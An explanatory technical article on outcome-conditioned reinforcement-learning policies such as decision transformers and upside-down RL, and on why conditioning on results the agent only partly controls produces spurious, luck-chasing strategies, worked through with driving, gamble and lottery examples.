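# What goes wrong when policies are conditioned on variables the agent can influence

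## Policies that are told what result to achieve

An outcome-conditioned policy chooses actions based on the present situation and a description of the result that should follow. Engineers build one by training a model on records of past behaviour to predict which action somebody took, given the situation and how things later turned out. To use the model, they specify the result they want and carry out the action it predicts. Most research on such policies belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards, though a language model prompted to write like an expert works on a similar principle. The method is simple and often works well, but its characteristic flaw is that the model learns which actions tend to accompany a result, whether or not they help cause it.

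Reinforcement learning models an agent's interaction with its environment as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward. In the advertising system of *C2* (2026), which bids in online auctions, the state includes the budget left, the time left in the campaign and the recent win rate, and the action adjusts the bidding parameters. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over the episode. The return-to-go at a given step is the total reward still to come.

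Reinforcement learning usually aims to find the policy with the highest possible average return, and usually does so by trial and error. When real money or real traffic is involved, mistakes may do too much harm, so offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset of episodes produced by an earlier policy. This behaviour policy, π0, may be a single program or a mixture of people and programs of very uneven skill. Copying the data outright (behaviour cloning) reproduces π0, including its mistakes. The hard part is using π0's records to learn a better policy.

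### The recipe

Several groups arrived at much the same answer around 2019:

1. Label every recorded step with something that happened later in the same episode, such as the return-to-go or the state the agent ended up in. This label is the conditioning variable, z.
2. Train a model to predict the recorded action from the state and the label. In symbols, adjust π(a | s, z) to maximise the sum of log π(a_t | s_t, z_t) over all recorded steps t.
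3. At use, supply a label of one's own choosing, the target, and take the action the model predicts.

Step 1 needs no human labeller, because the record already contains the rest of the episode. Step 2 is ordinary supervised learning and does not favour high returns, so any improvement over π0 has to come from the choice of target in step 3.

This is why these policies can, in principle, learn from mediocre data. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, pointed out that an episode with a poor return is still a good demonstration of how to get that return. The hope is that, with enough demonstrations at different levels of return, the model learns how behaviour changes with the return label and can then extrapolate to higher returns.

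When there are few states and actions, counting can replace a neural network. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam et al., 2019) defines the quantity to learn as the fraction of recorded segments starting in state s, lasting h steps and earning a total of d in which the first action was a. In the paper's toy example, the agent starts with two options. Action a1 earns 2 and leads to a second state, where the only action earns −1. Action a2 earns 1 and ends the episode. If the requested total is 1, the table of counts gives a2 for one step and a1 for two steps, because 2 − 1 = 1. When the states are camera images or joint angles, exact matches are too rare to count, so a network has to interpolate between them.

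### What the variants put in for z

Srivastava and colleagues implemented an idea that Schmidhuber (2019) had set out in general form in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. Standard methods predict reward from an action, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning takes reward as input and returns an action. Its label specifies an amount of reward and the time within which to obtain it. Any two time steps in a recorded run define a training example, so a run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples. Schmidhuber also proposed labels of the form "more than this much reward" and labels that specify a state to reach.

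Kumar and colleagues tried two labels, the return-to-go and an estimate of the action's advantage, and the advantage estimate worked better. An action's advantage is how much better it is on average than the behaviour policy's usual choice in the same state.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, dropped reward from the label. Their z is a state the agent reached h steps later, together with h. If an agent set out for the door but ended at the window, its record is still an example of how to get to the window. They also proved that if the environment is deterministic and the data-collecting policy gives every action a nonzero probability, the policy that best fits the relabelled data is also the best at reaching goals. Under the same conditions, a policy that stays within ε of it in every situation falls short by less than ε times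 the length of the episode. The argument fails when the environment involves chance.

All of these 2019 methods collected their own data during training. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the agent starts with random episodes, trains on the best ones so far, and then receives a target between the average return of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it. The episodes it produces with that target are added to the pool, and the cycle repeats. The two best-known papers of 2021 used fixed datasets instead.

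### Inside a decision transformer

The first of the two is the decision transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built on the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer reads a sequence of items, called tokens, and predicts what comes next from what came before. Chen and colleagues wrote each episode out as such a sequence, with three tokens per step:

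R1, s1, a1, R2, s2, a2, R3, s3, a3, …

Here R_t is the return-to-go at step t. R_t and s_t come before a_t in the sequence, so the model can use both to predict a_t, while a mask hides a_t and everything after it. The input covers only the last K steps, or 3K tokens (K was 30 in most of the Atari games). Training fits the output at each state token to the recorded action, using squared error for continuous actions such as motor torques and cross-entropy for discrete ones such as button presses. Chen and colleagues found no need to train the model to predict states or returns as well.

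In training, R_t is the sum of the rewards that actually followed in the episode. At use, those rewards haven't happened yet, so the operator supplies a target instead. Suppose the target is 10. The model takes the 10 and the first state as input and outputs an action. The environment gives a reward of 3 and moves to a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target, so the next return-to-go token is 7. If the next reward is -1, the token after that is 8. The subtraction keeps the token's meaning the same as in training, where it was the reward still to come. Bista (2026) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that each action depends on the rewards and states so far, and that the model does not lay down a plan at the start.

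The running total can drift to values unlike those in any recorded episode. This may be rare in practice. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), which applies a decision transformer to traffic signals along an emergency vehicle's route, found such drift in fewer than 2% of episodes at extreme targets, though its road networks were regular grids.

A small example from Chen and colleagues shows how the procedure can do better than its training data. The task is to find the shortest path through a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step until the goal is reached, and the training data are random walks. At a node two steps from the goal, most walks wander and have labels like −6 or −15, but the few that go straight to the goal are labelled −2. Asking for −2 at that node therefore selects the right edge, even if no walk in the data was good from start to finish. It helps that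 an edge in a graph always leads to the same place.

### How much of the return-to-go the model needs

For several years, most users of the architecture kept the full sequence, including old return-to-go tokens. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that all but the newest of these tokens are redundant under standard assumptions. Two successive tokens differ by the reward received between them, so the history of returns-to-go is equivalent to the latest one, which concerns future rewards, plus a list of past rewards. The past rewards add nothing if the observations and actions already determine what the agent can know about its present state.

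Their redesigned model leaves the returns-to-go out of the sequence and uses only the latest one, to rescale the network's final output just before it becomes an action. On nine standard simulated walking and running datasets, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert, the average rose from about 75 to about 83. Nearly half of the total gain came from a single dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that the redundant tokens do harm, but their own control experiment makes that doubtful. When they kept the old design and masked the older returns-to-go, the average hardly moved (75.0 to 75.3). Dropping the history did not hurt performance, which supports the argument that it is redundant, but most of the gain seems to come from the new way of feeding in the latest return-to-go.

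Sometimes, however, a reward reveals an event that the observations miss, so the old return-to-go tokens add information. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, merges the returns-to-go into the state tokens, which shortens the sequence by a third. The best version for the walking tasks used only the current return-to-go at each step, but for harder tasks with a simulated hand, the best results generally came from a version with access to the whole window.

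### The appeal, and the early results

Most reinforcement learning relies on a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from a given state or action. Learning one usually involves bootstrapping, which means building the training target for one state from the current estimate for the next. The targets therefore shift as the estimates change, and errors can compound. The problem is worse offline, where the estimates may be far too high for actions that don't appear in the data. The recipe avoids these problems because its training targets are recorded actions, which don't change during training.

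The benefit was clearest when rewards came late. Srivastava and colleagues changed their test environments so that the whole reward arrived at the last step. The conventional methods became unstable or very slow, or failed, while the upside-down agents kept much of their performance. One trained agent could also aim for many different returns. On a simulated moon landing, the returns requested and obtained had a correlation of about 0.98.

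The scores of these policies were mixed from the start. Kumar and colleagues reported that their method scored significantly below the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. Chen and colleagues' decision transformer did better in 2021. They compared it mainly with conservative Q-learning, a value-based method that deliberately lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. On nine walking and running datasets, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning. On Atari, it was competitive in three of four games but scored far lower in the fourth.

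That lead disappeared when Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, reran conservative Q-learning on a corrected release of the same datasets. It averaged about 81 on those nine, against the same 75 for the decision transformer. Their more lasting result was that a simple network, with its size and regularisation tuned, came close to the decision transformer on the walking tasks (54.7 against 57.0, with random-policy data now included). Their version of RvS, which stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, uses a network with two hidden layers that takes the state and the label side by side. The label is either the average reward over the rest of the episode or a state to reach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws the natural conclusion that the method works because of the conditioning and that the transformer is optional.

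The choice of z mattered a great deal. In a set of mazes, the same simple network scored 25.6 when the label was reward and 53.5 when it was the goal's location, slightly above the best value-based result reported. That comparison favors the goal-conditioned network a little, because a goal label requires someone to know where the reward is. On data from random policies, the method scored only 3.8, against 10.1 for conservative Q-learning.

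Emmons and colleagues also varied the target return on a dataset that mixed episodes from a mediocre policy with episodes from an expert. A target of 100 gave a return of about 70, a target of 110 gave about 105, and no target gave a return in between. The target mostly selected which kind of demonstration to imitate, rather than adjusting the return gradually. They had to find a good target for each task by trial and error in the environment, which a strictly offline learner cannot do.

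*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) places decision transformers within the wider practice of imitating the best episodes. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested whether a decision transformer does more than that, by comparing it with a clone trained to imitate only the top 10% of the data. Where data were plentiful, the two scored about the same, 56.7 for the clone and 56.1 for the decision transformer. Where data were scarce, the clone did far worse, and in the Atari game Breakout it scored 28.5, against 267.5 for the decision transformer. The decision transformer had evidently learned something from the poor episodes that it could use when the target was high.

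As of 2026, this method is regularly used in online advertising, where live experiments cost money and logs are plentiful. *PlatformBid* (2026) describes generative methods, including decision transformers, as the state of the art in automated bidding. In the emergency-vehicle system, a dispatcher sets a high target to clear the road aggressively or a low one to spare other traffic. Robotics groups use a related method that conditions on estimated advantage. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, uses that method as a baseline.

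## Evidence for a result and causes of a result

Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the training recipe has a known end point. The policy that best predicts the recorded actions is P(a | s, z). This is the fraction of cases in which the behaviour policy took action a, counting only the times it was in state s and z came about later. There are two ways to split the joint probability of the action and the outcome:

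P(z | s) · P(a | s, z) = P(a | s) · P(z | s, a)

P(a | s) is just the behaviour policy, π0(a | s). Dividing both sides by P(z | s) gives Bayes' rule, in the form that Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived for return-conditioned policies:

π(a | s, z) = π0(a | s) · P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

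The new policy is the behaviour policy with each action's probability reweighted by how strongly that action is evidence of the target. If z followed action a twice as often as it followed the behaviour policy's actions on average, a becomes twice as likely. An action that made no difference to how often z occurred keeps its old probability, and an action the behaviour policy never took stays at zero whatever the target.

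Everything on the right-hand side describes the people or programs that produced the data. P(z | s, a) is how often z happened when they took a in s, which depends on what they knew and what they did afterwards. The formula also uses only the probability of z, so it doesn't distinguish near misses from disasters among the episodes where z didn't happen.

When z is success, P(z | s, a) is the success rate after taking action a in state s. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) applies this case to language models trained on their own graded answers. It also covers the opposite case, in which conditioning on failure multiplies the original probability of each action by that action's failure rate divided by the overall failure rate.

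### Two roads

Suppose the drivers in a town can reach the harbour by a shortcut or a main road, and toss a coin to choose between them. The shortcut crosses a railway. It takes 20 minutes if the gates are open, which has probability 0.3, and 60 minutes otherwise, for an average of 48. The main road takes 20 minutes with probability 0.1 and 30 minutes otherwise, for an average of 29. The drivers average 38.5 minutes over both roads.

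An engineer trains a policy on a log of these trips and asks it for a 20-minute trip. Of the logged trips, 15% took the shortcut and lasted 20 minutes (0.5 × 0.3), and 5% took the main road and lasted 20 minutes (0.5 × 0.1). Three-quarters of the 20-minute trips therefore used the shortcut, so the policy takes it 75% of the time. Its average trip lasts 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 29 = 43.25 minutes, nearly five minutes longer than the coin-tossers' average.

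Other targets give quite different policies:

| Target | Share of trips by the shortcut | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None (copy the drivers) | 50% | 38.5 |
| 20 minutes | 75% | 43.25 |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 29 |
| 30 minutes or less | 23% | 33.4 |
| 60 minutes | 100% | 48 |
| Anything but 20 minutes | 44% | 37.3 |

Asking for 30 minutes gives the best policy, because only the main road ever takes 30. Asking for anything other than 20 minutes works better than asking for 20. More data would not change these results, because the calculation already uses the true frequencies.

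*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy consistent if its average result equals the target it was given. The 20-minute policy misses its target by more than 23 minutes, so it is not consistent.

Still, the shortcut does make a 20-minute trip more likely, and conditioning the policy on 20 minutes raises the chance of one from 20% to 25%. That helps someone whose ferry leaves in exactly 20 minutes, though always taking the shortcut would raise the chance to 30%. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) uses the evidence ratio to measure how much an action contributed to a given return, as 1 − π0(a | s) / P(a | s, z). For a 20-minute trip, the shortcut scores +1/3 and the main road −1.

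The engineer, however, presumably asked for 20 minutes only because shorter trips are better. Repeating the procedure just meets the literal request more often. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that if each new policy supplies the data for the next round, success conditioning converges on the highest success rate possible with the actions the first policy used. Here, the shortcut gives that rate. Its share rises to 90% in the second round and 96% in the third, while the average trip lengthens towards 48 minutes.

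### Four ways an action can be evidence

In this story, the shortcut is evidence of a quick trip because the gates are sometimes open by luck. If we select only the 20-minute trips by the shortcut, we keep only the days when the gates were open.

Facts that the drivers knew but the record omits can have a similar effect. Some drivers may have heard on the radio whether the gates were open and used the shortcut only when they were. The log will then show quick trips by the shortcut that an agent without a radio cannot reliably repeat. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces a class of errors in sequence models to hidden facts of this kind.

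The evidence may also depend on how people usually drive the rest of the trip. Suppose the shortcut is the fastest route for anyone who takes a certain left turn, but most drivers miss the turn. The shortcut then looks slow in the log, so the policy avoids it, even if the policy would never miss the turn. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, call this predictor-policy incoherence.

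Finally, the result can depend on who is driving. If couriers drive fast and happen to prefer the main road, taking the main road is evidence that the driver is a courier, but it doesn't make anyone drive like one. A forum post, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, describes a decision transformer trained on human games and asked for a high score as trying to play like a human who gets a high score, which is different from playing in whatever way would score highest.

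### Three rules for choosing an action

Philosophers have long argued about a related question, whether an agent should judge an act by what it indicates about the outcome or by what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls an act auspicious if it is a sign of a good outcome and efficacious if it helps produce one. Each side has its own decision rule, and the conditioned policy uses a third. Let Y be the result that matters, such as travel time or return.

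- **Sampling from P(a | s, z).** The agent fixes a target z and draws an action in proportion to how often that action accompanied z. Outcome-conditioned policies work this way.
- **Evidential decision theory.** The agent takes the action with the best average result given that action, E[Y | s, a].
- **Causal decision theory.** The agent takes the action with the best average result under an intervention, E[Y | s, do(a)]. Here do(a) means that something outside the situation sets the action, so that the action is no longer evidence about its usual causes.

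Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, identify where evidential and causal decision theory differ. Let k be a fact that the agent can't see and its action a can't change. Both theories average the result over the possible values of k, but evidential decision theory weights them by P(k | a) and causal decision theory by P(k). The two can disagree only if the action is evidence about k.

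One example is a parasite that makes its hosts sick and fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so an agent using evidential decision theory would not do it. An agent using causal decision theory would, because petting the kitten doesn't cause infection.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is harder than that example, where causal decision theory seems obviously right. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured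 taking one.

Evidential and causal decision theory also give different answers in the more ordinary case of the drivers with radios. Suppose the gates are open on half of all days. The shortcut takes 20 minutes when they are open and 60 when they are closed, and the main road always takes 30. Because of the radio, 90% of drivers use the shortcut on open days and only 10% on closed days. Shortcut trips in the log therefore average 24 minutes, so evidential decision theory, applied directly to the log, recommends the shortcut. An agent with no radio would average 40 minutes on the shortcut, so causal decision theory recommends the main road.

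A defender of evidential decision theory could object that this agent knows it has no radio, so it learns nothing about the gates from its own choice of road, and that the 24-minute average describes other people's choices. That seems right, so one can see the mistake without settling Newcomb's problem. The mistake is to treat probabilities estimated from the drivers as if they described the agent.

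### Why removing hidden causes is not enough

When drivers toss a coin, their choice of road is evidence only about its own consequences, not about the gates. For every hidden fact k, P(k | a) equals P(k), so the comparison under both evidential and causal decision theory is 48 minutes against 29. Both theories recommend the main road, but the conditioned policy still takes the shortcut three times out of four.

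The two theories also agree in cases without coin-tossing. Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same answer once the agent can observe the hidden fact. According to *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013), they also give the same answer when the actions come deterministically from one unique policy. None of these cases involves confounding, meaning a hidden common cause of the action and the result. If the behaviour policy is deterministic, conditioning on a target reproduces that policy, because there is no other action to shift probability to. But if the behaviour policy varies its actions, sampling from P(a | s, z) can go wrong even without confounding, as it does with the coin-tossers.

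The conditioned policy fails because conditioning on a result changes the probability of everything that contributed to it, including factors the agent didn't choose. The gates are open on 30% of all trips by the shortcut, but on 100% of the 20-minute ones. The policy therefore learns from a selection of trips in which the shortcut never fails. Russo remarks that imitating the actions in successful episodes "cannot re-create the luck" that helped them succeed.

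Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes the same problem in a neighbouring family of methods. These attach a yes-or-no variable to every step, which comes out "yes" with probability e^r, where r is the reward (here always negative). They then condition on a "yes" at every step and read off the policy. No single target return appears anywhere. The value of an action nonetheless becomes

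Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and V is its value. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the plain average of V(s′). Taking exponentials first lets one very good possibility outweigh several bad ones that are more likely.

The size of the effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If the reward drops by one unit for every minute on the road, this method puts 75% on the shortcut, almost the same as before. If the reward drops by one unit for every ten minutes, the method puts 42% there and averages about 37 minutes, slightly better than the drivers.

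Levine argues that the agent goes wrong by acting as if it had some control over chance events. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the resulting optimism an artefact of exact inference. Levine corrects it by holding the environment's probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy change, which restores the ordinary average over next states.

### What makes a strategy spurious

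A policy can be suboptimal without being perverse. With a target of "30 minutes or less", the conditioned policy still takes the shortcut on 23% of trips, but it does better than the drivers it learned from. Taking the shortcut under a target of 20 minutes is a worse kind of error and needs a precise name.

An action a in state s is a *spurious strategy* for the target z if it meets two conditions:

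1. P(z | s, a) > P(z | s). The action is evidence of the target in the data, so conditioning on the target makes it more likely.
2. If the agent itself takes a, with its own information and its own later choices, the average result is worse than if it had drawn this one action from π0(a | s).

"Result" here means whatever the target stood for. With a target of 20 minutes, the shortcut meets the first condition because 0.3 is more than 0.2. If the aim is a short trip on average, it also meets the second, because 48 minutes is worse than 38.5. For the passenger with a ferry to catch, the result is whether they catch it, and a 30% chance is better than 20%. The same action is then a sensible strategy, so whether a strategy is spurious depends partly on what the person choosing the target wants.

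The second condition uses the agent's own information, which matters in the story with the radio. The drivers there averaged 27 minutes, but an agent without a radio that copied how often they took each road would average 35. The shortcut, at 40 minutes, is slower even than that, so it counts as spurious.

The comparison is with the old habit rather than with the best possible action. Otherwise every cautious improvement would count as spurious too.

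### How much of the target the agent settles

Whether conditioning leads to spurious strategies seems to depend on how much influence the agent has over z.

At one extreme, z is settled before the agent acts and the agent can see it, as with the day of the week or the passenger's destination. Conditioning on such a variable is the same as adding it to the state. The policy learns what drivers did on Mondays, or on trips to the harbour, and its actions can't affect z. The operator can still do damage by entering a false value, such as Sunday on a Monday.

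At the other extreme, the agent's actions completely determine z, as with whether a trip ever uses the main road, or the return in an environment with no randomness. Conditioning then works exactly, provided the target is possible and the policy conditions on it at every step. The formula gives probability zero to any action after which z never happened, so the policy never takes a step that rules z out. By the last step, only actions that produce z are left. This is why the graph search and goal-reaching results in the early papers were so good.

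Most results people care about, such as travel time, profit and winning a game, depend partly on the agent's choices and partly on other things. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits a return into the usual average, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of chance. For a 20-minute trip by the shortcut, the split is 38.5 + 9.5 − 28. The driver's choice adds 9.5 minutes on average, but luck took 28 minutes off this trip. For a 20-minute trip by the main road, the split is 38.5 − 9.5 − 9, so the choice saves 9.5 minutes on average and luck took off another 9. Both trips carry the label "20", which is the only information the policy has about them.

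Yang and colleagues argue that a good policy should maximise over what it controls and average over what it doesn't. In 1980, the philosopher Brian Skyrms built a version of causal decision theory on much the same division, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He separated the factors an act may influence from those it may not, and weighted the second group by probabilities that do not depend on the act. Conditioning on a return ignores this division because the return combines the effects of both groups in one number. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove that policies of this kind can reliably reach only targets that are independent of the environment's randomness.

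This suggests a thesis worth testing, that partial influence causes the trouble. Conditioning is safe if the agent can see z but has no influence over it, or if the agent controls z completely. If its influence is partial, spurious strategies are possible but not inevitable. The drivers' choices only partly determine whether a trip takes 30 minutes, yet 30 was the best target in the table.

Luck and hidden facts fit the thesis easily because they determine the part of the result that the agent doesn't control. The agent's own later choices fit less neatly because the agent controls them, even though its current action doesn't. The formula fills in these choices based on other people's habits.

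The driver's identity fits the distinction between evidence and causes least well. An operator might condition the policy on the label "courier", which was settled before the trip began and which no choice of road can change. In that respect the label is like the day of the week, but the agent is not a courier. Ortega and colleagues raise a more general form of this worry. They argue that choosing a goal is itself an action, so a model that treats the chosen goal as an observation will draw false conclusions about hidden facts. If they are right, conditioning on a target can cause errors even when the policy has no influence over that target.

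## Results that depend partly on luck

Of the four ways an action can be evidence for a result, luck is the easiest to isolate. Paster and colleagues did so with a game of one move, which leaves no room for hidden information or later choices. The player has three options:

- The large gamble pays 5 or −15, with equal probability.
- The small gamble pays 1 or −6, with equal probability.
- The sure payment is always 1.

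Their average values are −5, −2.5 and 1, so a sensible player takes the sure payment every time. The training data come from a player who picks each option a third of the time. Bayes' rule then settles what the conditioned policy does for any target:

| Target | Large gamble | Small gamble | Sure payment | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copy the data) | 33% | 33% | 33% | −2.17 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5 |
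| 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% | −0.17 |
| 1 or more | 25% | 25% | 50% | −1.38 |
| −6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | −2.5 |
| −15 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5 |

The highest return in the data is 5, and only the large gamble produces it. A policy conditioned on a return of 5 therefore always takes the large gamble, and its average return is −5. Conditioning on −15 gives exactly the same policy, because −15 also comes only from the large gamble.

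Asking for a return of 1 works better, but still not well. Half of the small gambles pay 1, and so do all of the sure payments, so a third of the games that returned 1 were small gambles. The policy therefore chooses the small gamble a third of the time, and its average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17.

Conditioning fails differently for the two targets. With a target of 5, it draws the policy towards the large gamble, which is a bad action and a spurious strategy in the sense defined earlier. With a target of 1, it improves the policy, but not enough. It eliminates the large gamble and doubles the share of the sure payment, but the small gamble keeps its original share of a third because a target of 1 leaves out the games that returned −6, which are the evidence against it.

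An actual decision transformer, trained on 100,000 random plays, came close to these figures. Its best average over all the targets was −0.02, while conservative Q-learning learned to take the sure payment and scored 1.

### Asking for less, and collecting more

In a starker example from Yang and colleagues, one action has a 1% chance of giving a reward of 100 and otherwise gives nothing, while another always gives 10. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 always chooses the first action and gets an average reward of 1.

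The lottery's long odds have no effect on the policy. A rare target makes both P(z | s, a) and P(z | s) small, and the policy depends only on their ratio. Even if the chance of winning were one in a million, the policy would still play every time.

A less ambitious target fixes the problem only in some cases. A target of 10 works in the lottery, just as a target of 30 minutes worked for the two roads, but no target in the table above gets an average return of 1. Even where a good target exists, the operator can't identify it from the returns in the data.

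Collecting more data or training a larger model does not fix this problem, because the model's predictions are already right. A third of the games that returned 1 were small gambles, and a better model will reproduce that fraction more exactly. Paster and colleagues tested this on 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. Their decision transformer won a little under 60% of its games, against 70% for conservative Q-learning. Training it on all five million steps instead of 5% of them made no difference.

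### How far a policy can fall short

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. They consider episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the return is at most H. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earn exactly the target return.
2. **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the probability of anything else happening is at most ε.
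3. **Bookkeeping.** The target falls by the amount of each reward received, as in a decision transformer.

Then, with unlimited data,

average target − average return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

The proof adds up the losses from two kinds of bad luck. While the policy is in use, something unusual happens in at most a fraction εH of episodes, and each of these loses at most H, which contributes εH². The remaining ε(1/α + 1)H² covers sequences of actions that would normally miss the target, but that the policy learned because they once hit it by chance. These flukes are rare in the data as a whole, but the policy imitates only the fraction α of episodes that hit the target, and flukes can make up a much larger part of those. This is why ε is divided by α.

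Suppose each episode has ten steps, one episode in ten reaches the target, and something unusual happens once in a thousand steps. The shortfall is then at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2, out of a maximum return of 10. If unusual events are ten times as common, the bound rises to 12 and guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing if unusual events stay at one in a thousand steps but only one episode in a hundred reaches the target.

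An almost deterministic environment is enough only if unusual events are also rare compared with episodes that reach the target, and an ambitious target makes those episodes scarce. Yang and colleagues' lottery is 99% predictable, but if half the episodes in the data include it, only one episode in 200 returns 100, and all of those returns are due to luck.

When ε is zero, the bound is also zero, so a policy that conditions on the best achievable return is optimal as long as that return occurs in the data. The starting state can still be random, because the policy sees it before acting.

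Three one-step problems (bandits) show that the bound cannot be much tighter. In each, ε can be any small number, such as 0.01.

- **One action.** It pays 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. A policy asked for 1 averages 0.01, a shortfall of 0.99, and the theorem allows 1.02. No policy could have done better here, so only the target is at fault.
- **A safe action and a gamble.** The safe action always pays 0.99. The gamble pays 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, and the data contain both equally often. A policy asked for 1 always gambles and averages 0.01. Asking for 0.99 puts this right.
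- **A neglected good action.** The good action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and the bad one pays 1 with probability 0.01, but the behaviour policy takes the good action only 1% of the time. A payment of 1 is then equally likely to have come from either action, since 0.01 × 0.99 is the same in both orders. A policy asked for 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, when 0.99 was available.

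The neglected-action example is the strongest argument against the advice to set a lower target. The only other return in the data is 0, and a policy given that target takes the bad action more than 99.9% of the time. No recorded episode earned anything in between, so the formula is undefined for a target of 0.5 and a neural network would have to extrapolate. Setting the target to 1 does raise the average return from 0.02 to 0.5. As with the small gamble, conditioning helps, but not enough to overcome the original policy's strong preference for the bad action.

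### Why the early tests looked good

The tests that made decision transformers popular were simulated walking and running tasks and Atari games. Paster and colleagues point out that these are deterministic or nearly so. If a sequence of button presses earned a high score once, it will usually do so again, whereas driving and conversation are less predictable. In the theorem's terms, ε was close to zero in these tests, so multiplying it by 1/α still gave a small number.

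Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments also used deterministic environments, so they tested coverage rather than luck. In one, a point moves around a plane with a goal region in the middle, and the data are random walks that drift towards the top right. When the reward increased smoothly towards the goal, return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as the best value-based method. The researchers then surrounded the goal with a ring where the agent lost a point at each step. Most walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns almost vanished from the data, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to get one. The amount of data needed to cover a good return can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

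Value-based methods performed best on most standard benchmark datasets. The main exception was a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, where the decision transformer did better. The data for that task consisted of only 25 good human demonstrations.

A more recent test reintroduced chance and found little harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a shop with 30 units of perishable stock and 20 periods to sell them in. Demand is random, and its average level switches unpredictably between four values. The training data are 500 episodes from a sensible but noisy pricing rule. The simple RvS network earned 97.0% of the best possible average return and the decision transformer earned 96.3%, compared with 92.6% for conservative Q-learning.

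That sounds like a counterexample, but plain behaviour cloning earned 96.8%. RvS's lead over it is within the margin of error, and the decision transformer was slightly behind. Nearly all of the performance came from the pricing rule in the data. When 90% of the recorded prices were instead drawn at random, the return-conditioned policies fell to 86%, while conservative Q-learning stayed near 92% and cloning stayed at 95% or above. (Cloning could still pick out the sensible price in each state because it remained the most common one.)

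The choice of target probably also helped. The policy in the simulation was conditioned on a return of about 184, the value of the optimal policy from the starting state, rather than on the luckiest return in the data. Finding that value requires solving the pricing problem first.

### Planners that choose their own luck

The same optimism appears in methods that do not condition on a return. The trajectory transformer, which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts the states, actions and rewards of whole episodes. To choose an action, a program uses beam search, a procedure from language modelling. It generates many possible continuations with the model, extends the most promising ones step by step, and carries out the first action of the continuation with the highest predicted return.

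A continuation contains the environment's moves as well as the agent's, so when the program picks the best continuation, it picks the best luck along with the best actions. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. One leads to 10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0, and the other leads to 6 or 4, for an average of 5. Beam search finds the continuation that ends in 10 and so takes the risky action. A decision transformer with a target of 10 also takes the risky action.

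In a simple driving task, a car follows another car for ten seconds. It earns a point per metre but loses 100 points if it crashes. Half the time, the car in front brakes hard at the last possible moment and stops just before the 70-metre mark. The rest of the time it speeds away. The follower can't tell in advance which will happen. The data come from a range of automatic drivers, some cautious and some so aggressive that they crash.

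| Method | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision transformer, highest return in the data as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision transformer, average return of the best driver as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
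| Best driver in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

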